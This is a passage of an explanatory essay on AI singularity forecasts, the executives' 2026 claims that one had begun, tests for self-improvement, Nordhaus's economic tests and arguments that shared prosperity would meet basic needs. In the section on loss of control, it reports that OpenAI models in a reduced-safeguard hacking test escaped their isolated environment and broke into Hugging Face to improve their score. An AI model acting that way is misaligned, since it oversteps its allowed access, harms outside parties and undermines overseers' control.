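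Forecasts also depend, though less strongly, on whether organisers fix the probability and ask for a year ("When will there be a 50% chance?") or fix the year and ask for a probability ("What is the chance by 2044?"). AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one form or the other, and has found that fixing the year tends to produce later forecasts.

The forecast date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve through them before combining everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Suppose five researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% and 95%. The average is 44%, so a combined forecast based on averages would reach 50% soon after 2040. The median is only 20%, so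 a forecast based on medians would probably reach 50% much later. Researchers disagree about AI nearly this much, so a single date is a poor summary of their views.

### Good's century and the Maes-Garreau claim

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. None was, but he claimed only that the chance was above one half, so this alone does not show that his estimate was unreasonable. Another leading expert, the AI founder Herbert Simon, wrote in the same year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which also did not happen.

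One explanation for such dates is that people predict what they hope to live to see. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy, and the two roughly matched. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed a similar pattern among people who expected a singularity. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to the tendency of forecasters to favour dates just before the end of their lives.

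Individual cases for and against the law are easy to find. Good was 48 when he published his forecast. A British man of that age could expect to live until about 1990, so the end of the century lay beyond his likely lifetime, though he lived until 2009. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so his forecast fits the law only if one accepts his plans to live a very long time.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI around the time they can expect to die. Among 257 published statements about the future of AI made since 1950, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each to a single year and compared it with the year in which the forecaster could expect to die. If the claim were right, the differences would cluster around zero, but they found no such cluster.

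They did find that more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the forecast was made, and that forecasts that had already failed looked much like recent ones. This could explain what Maes saw without assuming that anyone feared death, because a person of 50 who says "in twenty years" names the year in which they turn 70. Twenty years is also convenient for forecasters, because it is soon enough for people to care and far enough away that few will hold them to account.

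Experts did no better at avoiding this pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between their dates and everyone else's. AI Impacts later divided the same collection more finely and found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, as one might expect of people who chose that work. Neither result shows which group is right about the dates still to come. The collection is also biased toward early dates, because someone who thinks AI is two hundred years away has little reason to publish a forecast.

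In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the wait shrank by 27 years while eight passed. If experts had only been repeating "twenty years from now", the wait would have stayed the same. Researchers were most likely responding to progress in language models, since the largest fall came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. They may have responded too much or too little, and the two latest waits, 24 years in 2023 and 18 years in 2024, are inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious.

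### Forecasts that were too slow

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2042, but short-term forecasts about AI have often underestimated progress, the opposite of Good's error. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of them by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42.

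Within weeks, an AI system also came close to the level that the institute's 2026 panel had forecast for the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that any AI system could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person 1.5 hours, by METR's measurements. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasting error is less serious than it looks, because that system already existed when the survey opened. The forecasters were partly relying on out-of-date information, which is a common problem for people outside the AI companies.

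Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. A reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Todd also checked his own March 2025 article, which critics had accused of believing company hype, and found its figures for the end of 2026 too low.

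His ranking reverses the usual advice to trust people with good forecasting records over people with something to sell. Superforecasters built their reputation largely by predicting political and economic events, where the best first guess is often that things will go on as before. That habit would have made their forecasts much less accurate during a period of unusually fast change, but would make them more accurate if progress slowed. Eighteen months is too short to tell whether change over the next decade will be unusually fast or slower. The panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which reports every five years, reached a similar judgement about the longer period. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that the panel concluded few people five years earlier had predicted where AI would be today.

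Famous predictions alone give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The one success was the forecast about the mathematics medal.

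The site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to have bold dates. Five cases is also a very small sample, and a strict verdict of "missed" doesn't show how late a prediction was. Amodei's company, Anthropic, reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its code in May 2026, so he was wrong by months rather than decades, at least for Anthropic. Hinton's 2016 prediction was a worse miss. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose work includes much besides reading scans. His error is more relevant to a forecast of mass unemployment than an error about a test score would be, because it concerns how AI's abilities affect employment.

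All these scored forecasts cover single abilities or a few years. They are a fair reason to move dates for human-level AI somewhat earlier than the slower panels put them, but they do not test the assumption that an intelligence explosion follows. The AI Futures Project is unusual in forecasting that event directly. Its leader's date had slipped to around 2030 by late 2025, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

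## How one could tell that a singularity had begun

By late 2026 several leaders of AI companies had gone from forecasting a singularity to saying that it had begun. Few said which event they meant. It could be Good's self-improvement loop, Vinge's limit on prediction, Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, or a break in the trend of economic growth. Each would leave different evidence, so the claim may be true for one and not the others.

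### The declarations of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was the most cautious speaker. Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that on 20 May Hassabis said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He was therefore treating the singularity as still to come.

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, had already made the stronger claim in January, and on 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity". The Israeli site Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* quotes him as adding that AI is already superhuman in many fields. His evidence was that AI systems had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. His claim is about what AI can do and does not clearly match any of the four definitions.

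Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast Relentless published on 25 July. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* quotes him as adding, "This is the moment." He meant the moment that he and his colleagues had discussed, not very seriously, over lunch a decade earlier, according to Vesti.bg's *Чаках това през целия си живот*.

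Altman had been more precise in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which researchers use AI to help build better AI, and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with no human involvement. Fortune (2025) took the title to mean that he expected a fairly slow takeoff. On that reading, the singularity began when AI became useful to AI researchers, a much easier condition to meet than Good's.

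Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most reasoned version on 17 October, in the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he said. According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that better AI helps researchers make discoveries, which improve technology and infrastructure, which in turn make it possible to build better AI. This resembles Good's loop, except that Clark's still includes people and physical equipment. Report.az's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays Reuters, instead explains his singularity as AI development outpacing human control. These are different events, and the finance officials in the audience could have understood him to mean either.

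### The replies and what each side has at stake

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, said that neither he nor Altman believed it. Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be an odd prediction if AI were already improving itself. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, said that rapid progress is not itself a singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. Only James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman.

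The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the word. He went through several definitions and found that none fitted. He also returned to a public bet about ten things that an AI as good as the best people should be able to do. By his count, current systems can do no more than two. The bet is a reasonable test of AGI but a weaker test of Good's loop, because a system could take over AI research while failing at most other work. Marcus expects no singularity this decade and doubts that any single moment will ever deserve the name.

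Altman, Musk and Clark all have products to sell, and a belief that history has reached a turning point helps to attract customers and investors. But Clark also used his lecture to ask for "unusual and serious rules", which a company would be unlikely to request merely as advertising, though rules can also favour the companies that are already ahead. The critics have interests of their own. Marcus has his bet and a long public record of scepticism. Hoque points out in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* that Yann LeCun, who left Meta and argues that language models are a dead end for superintelligence, has a start-up that raised $1.03 billion to try another approach.

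People's career choices are slightly better evidence of their beliefs than their interviews are. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Hassabis was giving up daily management to concentrate on AGI, and that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to found a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. These moves suggest that both men are sincere. But Dean presumably thinks that this research has not yet been automated, since he is founding a company to automate it.

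### Testing for Good's loop

If Good's loop were running, AI would keep improving faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Both are still growing, so faster progress alone does not show that the loop is running. The gains from automation do not yet seem large enough to replace that growth.

Some parts of the loop do seem to work. In an Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview sped up code that trains AI by a factor of about 52 on average, compared with about four for a skilled person. In another experiment, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best available one. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic said that its models still had much worse judgement than people about which goals to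 pursue. If people have to choose each problem, the time they take limits how fast the loop can run.

Model release dates look like more direct evidence of acceleration, but they show little about how much better each model was, because companies decide for themselves what deserves a new name. Shivam cites gaps of 444, 186 and 73 days between Anthropic's leading models, followed by an average of about 60 days in 2026. The second and third gaps were each about 40% of the one before. If that had continued, infinitely many later releases would have fitted into about seven weeks (73 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 49 days). Instead the gap levelled off at around two months.

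A common objection is that present systems do not learn while they run. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) makes this argument, and Srugim quotes two of the university's researchers, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, as saying that a model which broke into other computers during a test was unchanged afterwards. This limitation matters for many kinds of work, but it is not decisive against Good's argument. His machine designs a better machine and need not change itself, and a model that never learns anything new could still write the program that trains its successor.

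Two South African experts whom TechCentral interviewed agree that self-improvement is the right test but disagree about the result. The investor Steven Boykey Sidley expects Claude to design and write the next version of Claude with human oversight "only at the edges", and considers the singularity under way. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, does not think it has begun. Sidley's evidence is partly a prediction, so as of late 2026 this test shows at most that a self-improvement loop may be close.

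### Testing for unpredictability and loss of control

Under Vinge's definition, even the best-informed people's forecasts should fail, and the cause should be an intelligence greater than ours. Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, but by months or a few years, and the leaders of AI companies have been fairly accurate over eighteen months. Clark himself presented a scenario for American output in 2030 in the lecture where he declared the singularity. As for the cause, Altman suggested in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030, so by his schedule it had not yet done so.

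Most of the argument about control concerns one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the models' safety measures reduced. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker over several days. Barrat took this as proof that AI was already out of human control.

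Losing control, in the sense that matters here, means trying to stop a system and failing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI could still shut the models down, and quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who said that AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Marcus adds that a person started the test and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. Jon Crowcroft, of the University of Cambridge, blamed a badly isolated test environment. These are good reasons not to call the incident a singularity. But the ability to shut the models down was of little use during the days OpenAI took to discover that its own models were responsible.

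The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a harder problem raised by Bostrom. Someone who falls into a black hole passes the point of no return while everything around them still looks the same. If a singularity is like that, people could not tell when they had entered it. That includes those who announce that one has begun, so the comparison does not support their claim.

### Testing for Kurzweil's singularity

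Kurzweil's version, in which people merge with machines, should be the easiest to recognise. Fortune describes it as an unmistakable break, and it has plainly not happened. A small number of patients have brain implants, mainly to restore lost abilities, and the implants have not made anyone a better scientist.

The weaker criterion, progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, has some support in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which its maintainers grouped into 372 families of related results. Li and colleagues note that three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. Mathematicians will need a long time to read the rest. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, so people can establish that a result is correct before anyone fully understands it. In this one field, AI can now produce results faster than people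 can absorb them, but most of the technology that people use every day has not changed nearly so fast.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A break in economic growth is the sign of a singularity that needs the least interpretation. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed seven tests that anyone could repeat as new figures came out, and set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth of 20% a year. He also warned that fast progress in computing need not make the economy grow faster, because electronic output can't replace food and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

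The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly buyers switch to something as it gets cheaper. If σ is above 1, they buy so much more of the cheaper thing that its share of spending rises. If σ is below 1, its share falls, and further progress in making it matters less and less. Either consumers or producers can make this switch, and the evidence would be different in each case.

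A singularity driven by demand would show up in what households buy. Suppose productivity grows by h₁ a year in information goods and h₂ in everything else. The ratio of spending on the two then grows at the rate

(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

Nordhaus used σ = 1.25, h₁ = 10% and h₂ = 0, so the ratio grows by 2.5% a year. Computers accounted for about 2% of consumer spending in 2000, and at that rate their share would reach 2.6% ten years later, almost exactly what happened. But going from 2% to 80% would take about 210 years, or 53 years if σ were 2. The date therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly.

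A singularity driven by supply would show up in how firms produce and who receives the income. Let K be the stock of information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment, and let A be its productivity, which grows at a constant rate h. If σ is above 1, firms rely less and less on labour, and output approaches Y = cAK, where c is a constant. If people invest a fraction s of output, then

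growth rate of output = h + s·c·A₀·e^(ht),

where A₀ is the starting value of A. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, although technology never improves faster than before. As with Kurzweil's double exponential, output never becomes infinite. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades and then goes off the chart after about 70 years.

The table gives his tests, using American data.

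| Test | What a singularity would produce | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Goods that get cheaper take a larger share | They tended to take a smaller share, 1929–2012 | Failed |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | About 1.3% a year since 1949, with a slight decline | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose about 0.5 points a year from 2000 | Passed |
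| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Failed |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rises very fast | Fell 0.2% a year, 2000–2012 | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Passed |
| Wages | Grow ever faster | Grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Failed |

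The economy passed two of Nordhaus's seven tests, but both trends were slow. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. If the trend continued, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to rise far enough. Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near.

More recent figures don't change the result much. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of non-farm business income at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves 46% for capital, and at Nordhaus's pace capital's share would take about 70 years to reach 80%. Output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, which is faster than in the 2010s but ordinary for the period since the Second World War. Spending on AI data centres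 has very probably raised the share of information capital. Even the extreme scenario that Clark presented, with output almost 50% higher by 2030, implies growth of just over 9% a year, less than half of Nordhaus's threshold.

Some engineers reply, as Kurzweil did, that official statistics miss much of what computers contribute. Nordhaus calculated that even if the statistics understated productivity growth in consumer information technology by 10 percentage points a year, the error in overall growth would be only 0.025 points, but his own numbers give 0.25, since he put those purchases at about 2.5% of output. An error of that size matters when productivity grows by 1.3% a year, though it is far too small to hide a singularity. The two tests the economy passed compare amounts of money, so they hardly depend on how well statisticians measure quality.

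The wage test has a more serious weakness. Wages rise in the simulation because firms always need some labour to go with their machines. In Nordhaus's analysis, if machines could completely replace a group of workers, those workers' wages would fall with the price of the machines. The argument from general prosperity concerns this case, so stagnant wages can't count as evidence against it. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the broader objection that the tests use data from a short period and a model with strong assumptions. All seven tests also measure economy-wide effects, so they would miss a loop that had so far sped up only AI research.

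### Why early acceleration is hard to detect

Even someone watching the research itself would have trouble recognising the start of a singularity. Improvements arrive at a constant rate in steady exponential growth and increasingly often in an intelligence explosion. But the time between improvements also varies by chance, and at first this variation is much larger than the trend.

Li and colleagues worked out how many improvements an observer would have to see before telling the two apart. They gave the observer every advantage: a complete record of when each improvement arrived, the rate at the start, and the exact amount by which each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. The observer decides once and may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case. If ℓ is the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the rate, the number needed is approximately

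n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3).

The next table uses the central estimates from the previous calculations of an explosion, in which going from full automation to infinity takes 17 to 19 months on average. The last row uses a direct calculation because the formula is less accurate for large improvements.

| Effect of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better | About 130 | 10 months |
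| 10% better | About 30 | Between 5 and 6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 7 weeks |

The observer can recognise the explosion with more than half the time remaining if progress comes in many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few large ones, because until then there are too few steps to judge by. A real observer would do worse, partly because not knowing the starting rate would probably raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. Outsiders also see product launches and unchecked manuscripts rather than a list of genuine improvements. If they have no idea how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough to rule out a very slight one.

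Economic statistics have the same problem over longer periods. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year by about 1.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists would need to compare two periods of about 70 years each to be fairly confident that average growth had risen by half a point, or two periods of 18 years each for a rise of one point. A jump to 20% growth would be obvious in the first year.

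Nordhaus thought the fall in labour's share of income would give people enough warning to prepare. That is plausible if growth speeds up over decades, as in his simulation. But if software progress exploded in a year and a half and the economy followed soon after, wages might begin to fall while statisticians were still revising their figures for the first year.

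## The argument that general prosperity would meet basic needs

The argument that general prosperity would support people even if wages collapsed requires only enough growth to make the cost of basic needs small compared with output, whether or not that growth comes from an intelligence explosion.

### Four premises

1. Output per person will far exceed the cost of basic needs.
2. People without wages will get a share of that output.
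3. The share will arrive before they fall into want.
4. The share will last.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold. If only the first failed, people would receive their share promptly and keep receiving it, but it would be too small to meet their basic needs. Governments might still be able to meet everyone's needs by taking a large part of output from its owners, but that is much harder than taking 1%.

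If only the second failed, great wealth and destitution would coexist. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, described the extreme case, in which robots fill warehouses with essential goods that people have no money to buy. If only the third failed, some people would lose their homes or their health before the payments began, and later prosperity would not undo all of that harm. If only the fourth failed, people would live well for a while, then lose their income when they had no jobs to return to and could no longer exert pressure by striking.

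Faster growth makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the third harder. Most versions of the argument include detailed reasons for the first premise and differ mainly in how people without wages would get their share.

### From shorter hours to pensions for everyone

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to keep earning their income through work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times as high after a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He called unemployment caused by labour-saving technology a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week.

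Sharing jobs by shortening the working week works if an hour of labour becomes more valuable. If hourly pay rises eightfold while the working week falls from 48 hours to 15, weekly pay is 2.5 times as high as before. If machines push hourly pay down instead, sharing the work divides a smaller sum among more people.

Keynes assumed there would be no major wars or major population growth. Both happened, but his forecast of living standards has proved accurate, according to Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*. The fifteen-hour week he also predicted never came. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. The century since Keynes's forecast is therefore good evidence that output can grow as much as he hoped, but not that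 everyone shares in the growth.

Moravec thought shorter hours would not be a lasting solution, because robots would eventually do so much that the average working day would have to fall almost to zero. He also doubted that people could all make a living by selling services to one another. Service workers depend on customers who earn money in industries such as farming and manufacturing, and robots in those industries would not buy haircuts or concert tickets. The owners would still have money, so everyone else would compete to serve them, much as townspeople once served a landed gentry.

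Moravec expected voters to reject such a society. He mentioned a proposal from the early 1980s by James Albus, a government automation expert, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec's own plan was to tax robot companies and pay out the money through Social Security, the American public pension system, while gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said that people who had lost their jobs to automation would retire first, starting with the oldest. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article about his later book, reports that he thought humanity's retirement could begin as early as 2050.

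This plan addresses the second premise with a tax and an existing agency to pay out the money, but it makes the fourth premise depend on politics. Moravec wrote that protecting these pensions would be the main job of voters, and he expected companies to leave places that taxed them too heavily. His best real example was the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers filled the role he expected robots to fill, and governments gave citizens free health care, schooling and undemanding jobs. The example shows that a government can support citizens whose labour it hardly needs. But the foreign workers did not get the same share, so the example is less encouraging for people outside the countries that own the robots.

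### Falling wages and rising investments

Hanson put both sides of the argument into one model. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for output,

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ, with L = H + U.

Here A is general technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machines U that can do the same work. The exponents determine how much each input contributes.

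While such machines cost too much to be worth building, U is zero and the competitive wage is αY/H. Wages therefore rise with output per person, as they have for most of the industrial era. Once the machines are cheap enough, wages can't exceed the cost of having a machine do the same job. If interest rates are steady, wages then fall as fast as the price of computers.

In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, and growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once machines can replace people. The table applies those rates to someone who earns $50,000 a year at that point and someone who owns $25,000 of investments that grow with the economy. It assumes that the owner leaves the investments alone and that consumer prices stay the same.

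| Years after machines can replace people | Size of the economy | Yearly wage | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 | $25,000 | $61,000 |
| 5 | 9.5 | $8,800 | $237,000 |
| 10 | 90 | $1,600 | $2.25 million |

In the model, the economy is 90 times larger after ten years, but a person could not live on wages alone. In a more informal version of the argument, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson writes that any small part of the owners' wealth should be enough for people to live comfortably somewhere. Average human income in the model can keep rising if people together keep a constant fraction of all capital. The model doesn't show how they divide that capital among themselves, so people who own nothing still need somebody to give them a share.

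Wages need not collapse if buyers continue to value service by a real person. When Hanson let exclusively human work keep 5% of output instead of the original 25%, output doubled every 27 months rather than every 18. Wages fell to a fifth of their former level relative to output per person, then rose with the economy, at a rate that would take them past their old level after about five years. The outcome for workers depends heavily on whether rich people will still want human waiters, nurses and musicians when machines can do the same work for almost nothing.

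### Public funds and falling prices

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) warned that most people would end up worse off if policy did not change. He proposed an American Equity Fund to make everyone an owner. Each year, the fund would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in cash. It would then pay every adult citizen an equal amount.

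His estimate of the payment works as follows:

- American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within ten years, to $160 trillion in total.
- He assumed that the tax itself would lower these values by 15%, to $136 trillion.
- A tax of 2.5% on that brings in $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Altman gave the figure as $13,500.

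The official American poverty line for a person living alone was $12,880 in 2021. With growth close to the historical average, the fund would give a single adult roughly a poverty-line income. A higher standard of living would depend on AI speeding up economic growth or making goods cheaper. Altman expected both, and imagined housing, food and education halving in price every two years for decades. He acknowledged that American prices for housing, health care and higher education had been rising, and that redistribution alone would not work if they continued to soar.

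He also wanted to phase the tax in, reaching the full rate only after the economy had grown by 50%. That would take about 14 years at 3% annual growth, or about a year and a half at 30%. People would be in the most trouble if AI took their jobs quickly but the economy kept growing at an ordinary rate, because payments would still be small when they needed them.

By March 2026 Altman sounded less sure of a solution. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying "I don't think anyone knows what to do" about AI weakening labour's position relative to capital. The following month Fortune reported that OpenAI had proposed a similar scheme, a national wealth fund that AI companies would help finance and that would pay returns directly to citizens.

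Elon Musk predicted in a November 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that people would receive a "universal high income" instead of a basic one and would work only if they wanted to. He did not say how large the income would be or how it would be funded.

Kurzweil expects both transfers (income people receive without working for it) and very low prices. Axios' *Ray Kurzweil* (2018) reports his forecast that rich countries would generally have a universal basic income by the early 2030s, and the rest of the world by the end of that decade. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he also predicts cheap solar energy, food from automated vertical farms and 3D-printed houses. He thinks that once people no longer had to compete for physical necessities, their main struggle would be for purpose and meaning. Nautilus quotes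 his prediction that in the 2030s it would be "relatively inexpensive" to live at a level people now consider luxurious.

Ray Kurzweil uses the example of the mobile phone to answer fears that a wealthy elite would keep the gains. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, an exchange with the public-health academic Joseph Ting, he argued that only the rich can afford a new technology while it works badly, and that it is almost free by the time it works well. He estimated that the price of information technology falls by about 50% a year, which would bring a $1,000 product down to about $1 in ten years.

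Phones did spread this way, because manufacturers made more money by selling to billions of people than to a few, but those billions had incomes. A manufacturer gains nothing by cutting prices for people who have no money, so falling prices would make transfers cheaper without replacing them. In *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review of the 2024 book, Honigmann (2024) objected that each new technology would at first create losers faster than it improved life for society as a whole, and that political systems were not getting exponentially better at dealing with such problems.

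### How small a share would be enough

In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander addressed well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared they had only a few years to get rich before joining a "permanent underclass". He joked in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that their worst case was owning a moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. He made the argument seriously in the blog's *Open Thread 415*.

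If output per person becomes G times as large as today, dividing 1/G of the new output equally would give everyone today's average. Investments that keep pace with the economy would also become G times as valuable. Alexander used growth of 100 times, which he compared to the Industrial Revolution, and a million times, which he associated with colonising the solar system. The table adds two smaller increases and the time each would take at 30% growth a year.

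| Growth in output per person | $25,000 in shares becomes | Share of output that gives everyone today's average | Time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $50,000 | 50% | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | $250,000 | 10% | 9 years |
| 100 times | $2.5 million | 1% | 18 years |
| 1 million times | $25 billion | 0.0001% | 53 years |

The arithmetic is right, but applying it to real people requires several assumptions.

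- **Shares keep pace with output.** They might grow faster if profits take a larger part of national income. They might also fall behind if new companies capture most of the growth before ordinary investors can buy into them.
- **Money still buys what people need.** If rents rise a hundredfold too, $2.5 million pays for no more housing than $25,000 does today.
- **The transfer happens every year.** Alexander writes of redistributing wealth, but people need a continuing income, so a single gift of 1% would not be equivalent.
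- **The share reaches everyone.** One per cent of American output does nothing for people in Bangladesh if it all stays in the United States.

Investors also have to avoid selling their shares while the economy grows. Suppose investments return 45% a year, the growth rate in Hanson's example, and someone without wages spends $20,000 a year. Savings of $25,000 would run out in about 22 months. Savings of $50,000 would last, but after ten years they would be worth about $545,000, compared with $4.5 million if nothing had been withdrawn. Alexander accepts that people who lose their jobs early might run out of money before the economy has grown enough to help them, and advises having savings for that period.

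He argues that the transfer would happen because Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, far more than the 1% his argument requires. This is good evidence that rich societies can manage transfers on that scale. But much of the government's money comes from taxes on wages and goes to citizens who have worked or will work, so it is weaker evidence that the owners of machines would support people whose work nobody needs, especially people abroad.

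Private charity could in principle provide for everyone in the world if growth were extreme enough. Giving $500,000 to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $4.1 quadrillion. American billionaires could give that much by donating 1% of their wealth if they owned $410 quadrillion. They owned roughly $6 trillion in 2024, so their wealth would have to grow about 68,000-fold, which is just over 16 doublings. That would take about 370 years if their wealth doubled every 23 years, as an economy growing at 3% does. It would take 24 years with a doubling every 18 months, and four years with a doubling every three months.

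The sum is far more than basic needs require. Giving each person $5,000 would take between nine and ten doublings, and if billionaires gave 10% instead of 1%, they would need about three fewer. The calculation assumes that billionaires' wealth grows as fast as the economy, that the world's population stays the same and that the donors choose to give. It also has to measure wealth by the food, housing and medicine it can buy. The $4.1 quadrillion is about 35 times what the world now produces in a year, so if owners grew rich mainly because data centres became more valuable, there would not be enough goods for the recipients to buy.

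In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considers the possibility that superintelligent AI might govern benevolently and level out inequality, which would make such calculations irrelevant. He is not optimistic about this, because AI companies would have to let the systems follow their own moral judgment.

### Enough, more than now, and a fair share

People who promise prosperity often conflate three claims: that everyone's basic needs will be met, that people will be better off than they are now, and that the remaining inequality will be acceptable. Suppose someone earns $60,000 today in a country where the average income is $90,000 and basic needs cost $20,000. The economy then grows a hundredfold while prices stay the same, raising the average income to $9 million.

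| Her new income | Needs met? | Better off than now? | Share of average income (67% today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Yes | No | 0.3% |
| $200,000 | Yes | Yes | 2% |
| $9 million | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The outcome in the first row is enough for the argument from general prosperity, although she would lose more than half her income. Altman and Musk promise at least the outcome in the second. Alexander's 1% would give everyone today's average income. Most people earn less than that, so they would gain. Those who earn more would lose unless they also had investments.

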